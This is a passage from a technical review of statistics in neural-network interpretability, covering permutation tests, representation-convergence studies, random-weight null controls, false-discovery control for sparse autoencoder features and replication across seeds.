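The maxT procedure also needs far fewer shuffles than a Bonferroni correction. With 1,024 layer pairs, Bonferroni requires at least 20,479 shuffles before any permutation p-value can be significant. The maxT procedure makes only one comparison, between maxima, so it requires at least 19 shuffles, and a few hundred give a stable threshold. Each shuffle only requires relabelling the tables of inner products. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per layer pair for CKA.

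Kendiukhov's screen of gene embeddings could have used the same method. Its p-value of 0.006 for loops in lung tissue comes from the strongest of 12 layers. If there were no real loops and the layers were independent, the best layer would have a p-value this low about 7% of the time. The layers are actually correlated, and comparing the highest real score with the highest score from each shuffle would have given the correct figure.

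Repeating his whole search would be much harder, because a language model chose the tests as it went. A researcher would have to give the agent shuffled data, let it run all its rounds, and record its best finding on a scale that applies to every hypothesis. At 16 hours per search, the minimum of 19 repeats would take about 300 hours.

### What remained of the convergence claim

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 204 pairs of models, made from 12 language models and 17 vision models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between similarity and the language model's capability.

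| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA, which omits each item's product with itself | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes, the fit after rotating one set of vectors onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour agreement was almost unchanged, while the trends in the global measures shrank by roughly half or more. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are close to one another, not on the overall geometry.

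The global similarity itself remained, and all 204 pairs were still significant on both kinds of measure, most with p = 0.002, the lowest value that 500 shuffles can give. The increase with capability largely disappeared, though this is uncertain for linear CKA, where the correlation of 0.45 is not negligible. But the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models. If each model counted as one observation, a correlation would need to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

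Gröger and colleagues also report that the models do not agree on the distances between close neighbours. When they used a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close items, agreement was no longer significant for many model pairs. But at its narrowest setting, two items half a unit apart have a similarity of about 0.000004, while an item's similarity to itself is 1. The similarity tables then contain little except each item's similarity to itself, and uncalibrated scores were close to 1 for all models. The test may therefore have been unable to detect agreement.

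*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) examined distances more directly. It kept the neighbours that two models shared and weighted each by how closely the models agreed on its distance. If the two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at a tolerant setting, 0.39 at a stricter one and 0.00007 at the strictest of the three. At these settings, average agreement across the 204 pairs fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its unweighted level. Agreement has to fall as the requirement tightens, but its trend with capability also flattened, which is better evidence that the models are not converging on distances.

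They also argued that the convergence extends beyond the local level. The minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items, so it covers the whole collection. The researchers calculated the share of links that two models' trees have in common, correcting for the layer search as Gröger and colleagues did. The overlap was significant for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size. They considered the important difference to be between agreement on which items are related and agreement on how far apart the items are.

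The tree may be a less global measure than it seems. It must include every item's link to its nearest neighbour, because that link is the shortest way to connect the item to the rest. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that such links make up about 88% of those that vision and language models share. This would explain why tree overlap and neighbour overlap rank model pairs so similarly, with a correlation of 0.968. The remaining shared links are more numerous than chance would produce, but Shi and colleagues did not establish an increase with model size.

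### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also dispute that the global trend is lost. Layers differ in their effective number of dimensions, and therefore in their chance scores. The layer with the highest chance score can set the threshold for the whole model, even if the real similarity is in another layer.

Suppose one layer pair has a real CKA of 0.60 and a shuffled threshold of 0.20, and another has 0.62 and 0.58. The first pair alone would have a calibrated score of 0.50. But the real maximum is 0.62 and the threshold for the maximum is at least 0.58, so the calibrated score for the two models is below 0.10. A larger model with one layer that produces such a high shuffled threshold would appear less similar than a smaller model without that layer.

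This makes the calibrated score a poor way to compare models, and the convergence claim depends on that comparison. The p-values are still valid, because unrelated models have at most a 5% chance of passing. For the LLaMA-1 language models, Shi and colleagues found that calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. They could predict this drop from properties of the individual models. When they fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the model, the calibrated trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

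Researchers can standardise each layer pair's score by the mean and standard deviation of its shuffled scores before taking the maximum. This prevents one layer with a high chance score from dominating the test, which still corrects for the search as long as they do the same in every shuffle.

The result for neighbours has a different weakness, which is that the agreement between models shrinks as the collection grows. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) kept the original 1,024 items but looked for their neighbours in much larger collections. The share of an item's 10 nearest neighbours that a vision model and a language model had in common fell from 13.5% among 1,024 items to 0.8% among 15 million, which is still far above chance.

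In a small collection, the nearest image to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, and the nearest caption may be the only other caption about one. With millions of items, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while the nearest neighbour in the language model is a caption about the same type of car. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not fine detail. They interpret the neighbour agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that weakened as the same coarse overlap, measured in different ways.

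Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the stricter measure. The 10 nearest items are the closest 1% of a collection of 1,024 but only the closest 0.00007% of 15 million. Koepke and colleagues also found that the overlap stays stable if k is always 1% of the collection. But pairs of models of the same type, such as two vision models, kept their overlap in the larger collections even with k fixed, so some of the fall must reflect differences between vision and language models.

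Shuffling the captions could not have settled this dispute, because it tests only whether two models have anything in common, and two models that share a few broad categories would pass. It also treats the items as interchangeable, so if the collection contained many near-copies of the same picture, the shuffles would have to keep each group of copies together.

### The dead salmon

Large searches caused a similar problem in brain imaging. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis of the time found voxels (small regions of the scan) whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations.

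The researchers had deliberately left out a correction for multiple comparisons to show what could happen without one. A scan contains so many voxels that random noise will match the timing of the photographs in some of them. Testing 50,000 voxels at a threshold of 0.001, for example, would produce 50 false positives on average.

The maximum statistic works here too. A researcher can shuffle the labels of the photographs, recalculate the result for every voxel and keep the highest. Neighbouring voxels, like neighbouring layers, have similar signals, so this gives a lower threshold than the Bonferroni correction. Nichols and Holmes published a guide to permutation tests for brain imaging in 2002, seven years before the salmon study.

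### Sentiment in an untrained network

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, produced a similar result with BERT, an early language model. They replaced all its trained weights with random numbers, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and averaged the word vectors in each sentence.

Several of the main directions of variation in the sentence vectors correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the vectors, also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

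Some of the correlations could be due to chance. With 300 sentences there are up to 299 directions, and testing all of them at the 5% level would give about 15 false positives. But chance is a poor explanation for the probe's success on new sentences. A network with random weights still gives different words different vectors, so a sentence containing "awful" has a different average vector from one containing "wonderful". The probe can learn from this difference, even though the random weights encode nothing about what either word means.

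A correction for multiple comparisons or a second scan would have removed the salmon's result. Similar checks might not remove the untrained network's result, because the information about sentiment is there, though it comes from the reviews rather than from anything the network has learned.

### Testing against random weights

To find out what training adds, Méloux and colleagues run the same analysis on many copies of the network, each with different random weights. If b of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one, the p-value is again (b + 1)/(B + 1). They used 20 random networks in each of three experiments:

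- **Sentiment in BERT.** With 1,000 sentences, a probe on any layer of the trained network did much better than guessing. But no layer was significantly better than the random networks, although the later layers showed a growing advantage.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Probes tried to identify nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. Only the middle layers were significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than the one over guessing.
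- **Places in Pythia-160M.** Probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The random versions kept the trained vectors for individual words and randomised only the layers above them. The last few trained layers did better than these versions by about 25 standard deviations.

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, so a layer has to beat all 20 to be significant at the 5% level. The negative result for sentiment may therefore mean only that one or two random networks did as well. This makes it weak evidence that training taught BERT nothing about sentiment, especially since the later layers were improving. The result for places is much stronger. A gap of 25 standard deviations is too large to be an accident, even though 20 networks give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The size of the gap relative to the other random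 versions is harder to judge, because the paper describes a change in the probe's fit from about 0.12 to 0.38 as a decrease.

None of these p-values could remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers, because that would require at least 239 random networks. The maximum statistic would again require fewer, since 20 are just enough to compare the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network. This reduction matters more here than with shuffled captions because each random network has to process all the text again.

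The different null models rule out different explanations:

| Null model | What it makes unlikely if the result passes | What could still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled captions, with the layer search repeated | Width, or luck in choosing layers | Broad categories or other simple properties that both models encode |
| Shuffled sentiment labels | A chance match between labels and vectors | Words in the input that reveal the sentiment |
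| Random weights throughout | The input and the network's design alone | Anything that training changed, including the vectors for single words |
| Random layers with trained word vectors | The word vectors alone | Any other effect of training on the layers, such as a change of scale that helps the probe |

A trained network can beat random ones for many reasons, so passing this test is a low bar. Méloux and colleagues likewise call the removal of dead-salmon results "a very low bar for interpretability". The test also can't show that the network uses the information a probe finds. A probe may find a city's latitude in a layer even if the network never uses it to produce an answer.

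For gene embeddings, the equivalent test would run the same cell profiles through copies of scGPT with random weights. If the gene vectors from those copies identified regulatory pairs just as well, the signal would come from the cells' gene activity and not from training.

### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study did. Correcting for multiple comparisons was enough to fix the salmon study's result, because each voxel either responded to the photographs or didn't. In a neural network, several incompatible explanations can fit all the measurements.

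In statistics, a model is identifiable if different values of its parameters always predict different data. If two values predict exactly the same data, no amount of data can show which is correct. Méloux and colleagues think many explanations of neural networks have this problem.

Explanations based only on inputs and outputs don't establish how a network works inside, because two very different calculations can give the same answers. A network also often contains several pathways that could each produce the behaviour alone. Suppose a network can identify the subject of a sentence through pathway A or pathway B. A researcher looking for the smallest part of the network that still does the task may find A, while another finds B. Each can test the result against thousands of random parts of the network and get a tiny p-value. The p-values are correct, but they don't show which pathway is the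 single explanation, because both can do the task.

More data of the same kind would not help determine whether A is the only mechanism, since both pathways would still pass. Disabling A might help, because the network should then fail at the task unless B can take over. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models, where disabling an apparently important component sometimes has little effect.

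Méloux and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify which questions an explanation must answer, what forms it may take, and how to measure its errors before they look for one. The best explanation has the lowest average error over those questions. The task is identifiable if only one explanation has that lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. In the example, A and B are tied on questions about normal behaviour. Adding questions about what happens when each is disabled rules out both single-pathway explanations.

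Answering a wider range of questions takes more experiments, and allowing more complicated explanations makes it more likely that several will fit equally well. Some narrower questions are already identifiable. For example, the average effect of disabling one component has a single correct value. But we can't conclude from that value that the network performs the task in that component, because other components might also be able to perform it.

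The general argument is less well established than these examples. Méloux and colleagues call identifiability only a conceptual analogy for now, since nobody has yet formulated most interpretability questions precisely enough to prove whether they have a unique answer. The sentiment result in the untrained network also has a simpler explanation than identifiability. The researchers compared the probe with guessing, but the claim required a comparison with random networks.

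Kendiukhov's finding about the signs of regulation is similarly ambiguous, because coexpression might also explain it. Shuffling the signs more times would give a smaller p-value but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

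## False discovery control for sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder gives researchers one hypothesis to test for each feature in its dictionary. Researchers usually look for the features involved in a behaviour by comparing activations on two kinds of text and keeping those whose activations differ most. With tens of thousands of features, many of these differences can be due to chance.

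### Why the false discovery rate suits a dictionary

Family-wise control can work at this scale if the effects are large. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) studied GPT-2 small on indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model succeeded on 79.7% of 300 prompts. Of the 24,576 features they examined, 146 fired differently on failed and successful prompts after Holm's correction.

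Weaker effects would have been unlikely to pass Holm's correction, which requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/24,576, or about 0.000002. With 239 successes and 61 failures, a difference of half a standard deviation would give a p-value of about 0.0006 in a t-test, nearly 300 times the limit. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would accept that feature if about 280 features had p-values at least as low.

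Researchers normally then test a shortlist of features by other means, so it usually makes more sense to control the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of false positives among the findings. The exception is when the whole conclusion depends on a single feature, for example one used as the basis of a monitor for deception.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure guarantees control of the false discovery rate (FDR) only when the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense. Features in one dictionary are dependent because they jointly reconstruct the same activations. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), other kinds of dependence can push the FDR above the target by a factor of up to roughly the logarithm of the number of tests. For 24,576 features that factor is about 10, so a 5% target would guarantee only that the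 FDR is below about 50%.

### A decoy for every feature

The knockoff method avoids p-values. It creates an artificial decoy for each feature and checks how often decoys look more useful than the features they imitate. *Panning for Gold* (2016) introduced the version called Model-X knockoffs and applied it to the genetics of Crohn's disease. Enkhbayar adapted it to SAE features in four steps:

1. Build the decoys from the activations alone, without using the labels (here, whether a film review is positive or negative).
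2. Fit one logistic regression that predicts the labels from all the features and all the decoys together, with a penalty that pushes unhelpful coefficients to zero.
3. For each feature, subtract the size of its decoy's coefficient from the size of its own. Call the difference W.
4. Keep the features whose W is above a threshold.

Swapping any set of features with their decoys must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. A decoy must therefore have the same correlations with the other features as the original has.

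In this method, a feature is null if it adds no information about the label once we know all the other features. Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018), in *Robust inference with knockoffs*, explain that a null feature and its decoy are interchangeable, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of decoys that win by some margin therefore estimates how many null features win by the same margin.

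For a target FDR of q, the threshold is the smallest t that satisfies

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

Suppose ten features have W values of 1.4, 1.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and −0.4, and q is 20%.

| t | Features with W ≥ t | Features with W ≤ −t | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8 | 2 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 2 | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 7 | 1 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
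| 0.4 | 6 | 1 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The threshold is 0.5, and the method selects six features. At a target of 10%, it would select none, because the added 1 keeps the ratio above 0.1 unless the method selects at least ten features. If only five features in a dictionary were related to a task, the method would probably miss all of them.

Near-duplicate features also reduce its power. Suppose two features have variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.99. With Enkhbayar's construction, each decoy would have a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, and the regression could hardly distinguish the two. He uses one setting for every decoy, so if all the features had the same variance, a single pair like this would make every decoy in the set that similar to its original.

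### What 129 selected features mean

Enkhbayar applied the method to the third layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews. He tested 512 of the 32,768 features and selected 129 at a target FDR of 10%, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 decoys exceeded their originals by that margin, since 12 would give an estimated FDR of 13/129, just above 10%. This is fairly good evidence that many of the 129 features are related to sentiment, provided the decoys are adequate.

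The paper invites researchers to report that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives", but this is a stronger claim than the guarantee supports, because the guarantee only limits the average proportion of false positives over repetitions of the study. A method whose lists contained 5% false positives nine times out of ten, and 55% the tenth time, would also have an FDR of 10%. Enkhbayar ran the analysis with one random seed, and another set of random decoys could have produced a somewhat different list.

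He also concludes that the 75% of features he did not select are noise or spurious correlations, but this does not follow from the definition of a null feature. If one feature fires on "awful" and "dreadful" and another fires on almost the same sentences, each adds little once we know the other, and the method may fail to select one or both. Weak features can also fall short of the selection threshold. Of the 383 unselected features, 203 had a positive W and 180 did not. Because the split is nearly even, most of them may well be null, but they could include a few dozen weak sentiment features.

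Enkhbayar treats features with strongly negative values as actively misleading for the task. A simpler explanation is that null features score below their decoys about half the time, and the method uses the resulting negative values to set its threshold.

Enkhbayar's choice of the 512 features with the highest average activation also limits the result. The figure of 25% describes only these features, the most active 1.6% of the dictionary. The choice used no labels, so it could not have favoured sentiment features by luck, but a feature that fires only on a rare insult would have had little chance of being tested. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports that ranking features by a similar criterion, how often each one fires, favoured features that are always on. Every feature the ranking picked out as most interpretable had "the" as its top word. Seven of Enkhbayar's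 ten best features are active on more than half of the reviews, though they may still fire more strongly on one kind of review. A selected feature could also be standing in for one of the 32,256 that the regression left out.

#### Gaussian decoys for sparse features

The most serious doubt concerns the decoys, which Enkhbayar built as if the activations followed a normal (Gaussian) distribution. He acknowledges this in the abstract, but claims in his list of contributions that the method does not assume normality. SAE features are usually zero and otherwise positive. The third-ranked feature, for example, is active on only 5.2% of sentences. A normal variable with the same mean and spread would be negative on at least 41% of sentences and almost never exactly zero.

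A decoy built this way can match the correlations between features but miss other dependence between them. For example, two features that never fire on the same sentence may have only a slight negative correlation, and a decoy for one can reproduce that correlation yet still fire on some of the same sentences as the other. A null feature and its decoy are then not interchangeable, so W may be more likely to have one sign than the other.

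Barber and colleagues prove that the amount by which the FDR can exceed its target depends on how far the assumed distribution is from the true one. They show that small errors in the distribution do limited harm, but they also point to examples with heavy-tailed data where matching only the means and correlations was not enough. Nobody can tell from the 129 features alone how large the error is here, but a researcher could measure it by inventing labels that depend on a known set of features and counting the false selections. Researchers could also make better decoys by running the network on unlabelled text, which would give them more activations from which to estimate the distribution. Barber and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained a generative model to produce such decoys, with good results.

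#### Measures of separation

Enkhbayar selected features according to W, so the selected and rejected features were bound to differ in W. He nevertheless supports the selection with two measures of that difference. The average W of the selected features is 5.40 times the average absolute value of W among the rejected ones, and the two groups' means differ by 1.79 standard deviations. Selecting the top quarter of 512 random numbers from a normal distribution would give a difference of about 2.7 standard deviations by the same calculation. The ratio would be about 2, well below 5.40, but the higher ratio shows only that a few values of W are much larger than the rest.

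The regression's accuracy of 77.4% is also weak support, because he measured it on the sentences used for fitting.

Even a perfect selection would show only that these features help predict the label. Enkhbayar acknowledges that this does not imply causal importance.

### E-values from ablation experiments

A researcher can test whether a feature has a causal role by ablating it (removing its contribution) and measuring how the output changes. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera, ICML workshop poster, 2026) combines such experiments with FDR control, using e-values instead of p-values.

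An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the null hypothesis. You can think of it as the money a gambler has after starting with 1 and betting against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance of reaching 20 or more is at most 1/20, because otherwise the expected value would be above 1.

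In a simplified example, a researcher runs prompts one at a time, with and without a feature. The null hypothesis is that, on each prompt, removing the feature has at most a 50% chance of lowering the correct answer's score, regardless of earlier results. The e-value starts at 1, and the researcher multiplies it by 1.5 whenever the score falls and by 0.5 otherwise. If the null hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so the e-value does not tend to grow. If the score falls on eight of the first ten prompts, the e-value is 1.5⁸ × 0.5², or about 6.4. If the score keeps falling on 80% of prompts, the e-value will pass 20 after about 16 prompts in total.

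The researcher can check the result after every prompt and stop at any time, because no stopping rule makes a series of fair bets profitable on average. With an ordinary p-value, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first value below 0.05 would produce too many false positives.

#### The e-BH procedure

*False discovery rate control with e-values* (Wang and Ramdas, 2020) introduced e-BH, a version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for e-values. With K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate of α, e-BH finds the largest k for which the k-th largest e-value is at least K/(kα), and reports the k largest as findings. With four features and a target of 5%, the thresholds are 80, 40, 26.7 and 20. If the e-values are 100, 45, 30 and 2, the first three features pass.

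The e-BH procedure controls the FDR under any kind of dependence between features. Suppose it tests K features and declares R findings. Each false finding adds 1/R to the false share and has an e-value of at least K/(Rα), so 1/R is at most α/K times that e-value. The false share is therefore at most α/K times the sum of the e-values of all the true nulls. Each of these e-values has an expected value of at most 1, and there are at most K of them, so the expected false share is at most α. The proof doesn't require independence because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values.

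This protection reduces power. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) reports that the actual FDR is often far below the target, so the procedure misses findings it could have made. The loss is especially large when ordinary p-values are converted into e-values. Wang and Ramdas give one valid conversion, 1/√p − 1. With 89 features, a single finding would then need an e-value of 1,780, which corresponds to p = 0.0000003, whereas the usual Benjamini–Hochberg limit would be 0.0006.

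Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, point out that although researchers can stop at any time, collecting more data can undo a finding. With two features and a target of 5%, a feature with an e-value of 45 counts as a finding, but it no longer does if further prompts reduce the value to 30 and the other feature's e-value stays low. Keeping each feature's highest e-value so far would prevent this, but in their simulated example it raised the FDR to about 1.08 times the target. They propose converting the highest value M to √M − 1 or a similar quantity. This restores the FDR guarantee, but with √M − 1, a feature that would have needed an e-value of 40 to count as a finding on its own needs 1,681.

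#### Six features out of 89

Khera first tried the method on a synthetic task where the correct features were known. At a target of 5%, it made no false discoveries in any of ten seeds, which is consistent with the procedure being considered conservative. It recovered features more readily when their causal effects were larger.

On the indirect object identification task in GPT-2 small, it selected six of 89 candidate features, also at the 5% level. By the formula, each had an e-value of at least 89/(6 × 0.05), or about 297. Published interpretations of five of the six fit the task. This is encouraging, though it would be less surprising if the candidates were features that already looked relevant.

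Khera reports that knockoffs with Gaussian decoys found nothing on the same data. This may be weak evidence about the quality of the decoys. With Enkhbayar's threshold formula, a 5% target requires at least 20 selected features, so the method could not have returned only six, however clear the evidence was. The two methods also test different claims, because knockoffs test whether a feature helps predict a label, while Khera's method tests whether removing it changes the output.

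Ablation results can be confounded because removing any very active feature may disturb the network enough to lower its score. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* compares each feature with three controls that have a similar average activation. It ablates a feature by subtracting only that feature's contribution, rather than erasing its whole direction from the activations. If ablating a feature lowers the score more than ablating its controls does, there is stronger evidence that the feature has a specific role.

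### Why activations do not determine causal effects

Correlations in activations can't establish a feature's causal role, even with better statistics. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* Ordinary prompts show how the output varies only along the combinations of activations they produce, but an intervention can push the activations in a direction that none of those prompts produced. Two networks could therefore behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the intervention.

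Suppose two features always have the same activation, and the later layers use only the second. Both correlate perfectly with the output. Changing the first has no effect, but no score based on activations and outputs could reveal this, because the data for the two features are identical.

To measure the effect directly, Guo and colleagues used gradients, which give the change in the output for a very small change in each direction. They tested GPT-2, Llama 3.1 and two sizes of Gemma 2 on eleven tasks, including country capitals and arithmetic. They selected features with a method that allows for correlations between features, then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the FDR. For each feature that passed, they compared the gradient with the slope of a linear fit between the feature's direction and the output. The typical gradient effect was only 3 to 5% of the size the fit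 implied.

When they ablated single features, gradients correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97% of cases, compared with 17 to 35% for the linear fit. The linear fit scored below the 50% expected from guessing partly because they counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The fit used only activations at the last position in the prompt, where many of the features never fire.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the top-ranked feature hardly changed that probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example afterwards as an illustration, so it doesn't indicate how common such reversals are.

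They object that both Enkhbayar's and Khera's methods leave the gradient effect untested. This matters less for Khera, whose experiments measure the effect of ablating a feature, although that may not predict the effect of strengthening it. Gradients remained useful when Guo and colleagues pushed a feature by as much as its highest observed activation, but at five times that amount the predictions failed for most features. A large effect also doesn't establish that a feature is necessary for the behaviour or that its label is accurate.

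### "Reasoning" features that respond to surface cues

A feature can be statistically well supported and still be misinterpreted. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) examines features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by comparing ordinary text with text in which a model works through a problem. But worked solutions also contain more words such as "wait" and "let", so a feature that detects those words will pass the comparison.

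Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features that differed most between reasoning text and general web text for each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In the main experiments, the average difference was between 0.68 and 1.04 standard deviations. With 1,000 independent texts of each kind, even a difference of 0.68 would give a t-statistic of about 15, while a Bonferroni correction for 65,536 features requires about 5. Correcting for multiple tests would therefore have removed few of these features, if any.

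Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates became more active. These figures include effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations and use the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, between 23 and 66 of each 100 candidates had a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

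One study used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for 248 features that did not respond to inserted words. Gemini guessed what each feature detects, wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it, and paraphrased reasoning text so that the feature should stay inactive. It had up to ten rounds for each feature. None of the 248 met the study's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

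This is strong evidence against taking the label "reasoning feature" at face value, but a determined search might find exceptions for almost any feature. Running the same test on features whose meaning is well established would show whether any can pass. Ma and colleagues also do not rule out the possibility that reasoning is spread over many features.

They suggest that an SAE might prefer surface cues because its training penalises activity, so small contributions tend to disappear. Suppose a cue word contributes 1.0 along one direction, while the reasoning itself varies from text to text and contributes about 0.1 along each of 100 directions. If the penalty removes anything below 0.3, the cue remains and nearly all of the reasoning's contribution is lost. This simplified model covers only how an SAE encodes its input, not how it learns its features.

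In a small experiment, Ma and colleagues strengthened each of three top candidate features in Gemma-3-12B. None improved the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, or on AIME, a mathematics competition. The abstract describes the changes as minimal, but the GPQA score fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Strengthening the features clearly affected the output, but pushing any feature to twice its highest activation could damage the model's answers, whatever the feature represents.

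## Replication across seeds, datasets and models

Enkhbayar's 129 sentiment features all came from one trained autoencoder. Training another on the same data from different random starting weights would probably have given a partly different set of features. Researchers call this changing the seed, but they also use that phrase for much smaller changes, such as drawing a new sample of genes from stored vectors. Replication across three seeds can therefore be strong or weak evidence, depending on what changed between seeds.

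### What changes with the seed

Kendiukhov used different seeds to resample genes in the screen of 141 hypotheses and cells in the companion screen, but he never retrained scGPT. Other researchers retrain an autoencoder or the whole network with different seeds.

| What the seed changes | What stays the same | What disagreement between seeds would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Genes sampled, and their division into training and test sets | Network and databases | Dependence on a few genes or a lucky split |
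| Cells sampled | Network and genes | Noise in the averaged gene vectors |
| Training of a small predictor that uses the representation | Representation and data split | Luck in training the predictor |
| Starting weights of an autoencoder | Network and its activations | Features that depend on one training run of the autoencoder |
| Training of the whole network | Network design and training data | Structure peculiar to one trained network |

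Agreement between seeds protects only against errors that come from what the seed changes. For example, if the seed changes only which genes are sampled, a regulatory signal in scGPT that was an accident of one training run could still appear in every sample.

Suppose a measure's gain has a standard deviation of 0.03 between retrained networks and 0.01 between gene samples. A researcher who analyses one network with three gene samples would report a standard error of 0.01/√3, or about 0.006. But as an estimate of the average gain across networks of this kind, the result has a standard error of √(0.03² + 0.01²/3), or about 0.031, five times larger. More gene samples could not bring it below 0.03, but using three networks with one gene sample each would bring it down to 0.018.

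The right standard error depends on the claim. There is only one released scGPT, so testing a claim about that network doesn't require retraining it. But the title of Kendiukhov's paper is about what biological foundation models learn. For claims about those models in general, each trained network is one observation, and he studied two.

### Counting trained networks

In *Beyond Task Success*, Meng, Austin and Achim (2026) retrained whole networks to study how well an image network can be reused for another task. Reusing a network means removing the part that produces answers for the original task, freezing the rest and fitting a new rule for the new task. They compared ordinary training with training that also made the network preserve chosen information about each image.

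On a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, the extra objective lowered the average reuse score from 0.641 to 0.604 over 1,004 evaluations. The score was lower in all five pairs of networks. Evaluations of the same network share the random effects of its training, so the number of pairs is a better measure of the amount of evidence than the number of evaluations.

In another experiment, Meng and colleagues defined five levels of access to the information that later tasks would need. For each trained representation, they calculated a slope showing how much reuse improved with access. All five slopes were positive for each of two image-network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121. If each slope were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of five positives for one design would be 1 in 32.

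The average slope for ResNet-18 was 0.052, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.055. This interval comes from resampling the five slopes, which usually makes an interval too narrow. A t-interval would be about 1.6 times as wide, but still far from zero.

Retraining can also show how unrepresentative a single network might be. In five ordinarily trained networks, the score for recovering the chosen information averaged 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.18. With the extra objective, the average was 0.96 and the standard deviation 0.005. A researcher who had trained only one ordinary network could have greatly overstated or understated the objective's benefit.

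### Autoencoders trained on the same data

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. Features can appear in any order in a dictionary, so to compare features across autoencoders, they first paired them using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity.

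Features were matched twice, once by their encoder vectors, which determine when a feature fires, and once by their decoder vectors, which determine what it adds to the reconstruction. Two features counted as shared if they were paired both times with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

By this rule, dictionaries with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, shared 30% of their features. For the smaller Pythia-160M, dictionaries with about 33,000 features shared 42%. Among nine such dictionaries, about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

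The cutoff of 0.7 is lenient in that it allows an angle of about 45 degrees between two features, but chance matches would be extremely rare. Among 131,000 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, the closest to a given feature would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.07.

Many unmatched features looked interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and another language model given that description could predict with 87% accuracy when the feature fired. Yet its similarity to its counterpart in the second dictionary was only 0.10. A convincing description is therefore poor evidence that a retrained autoencoder would contain the same feature.

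Starting autoencoders from the same seed can make their features match better than they otherwise would. Balagansky and colleagues found good matches between features from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2. Paulo and Belrose learned from the developers of the autoencoders used in that work that the whole collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on this.

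#### Unstable features in a stable subspace

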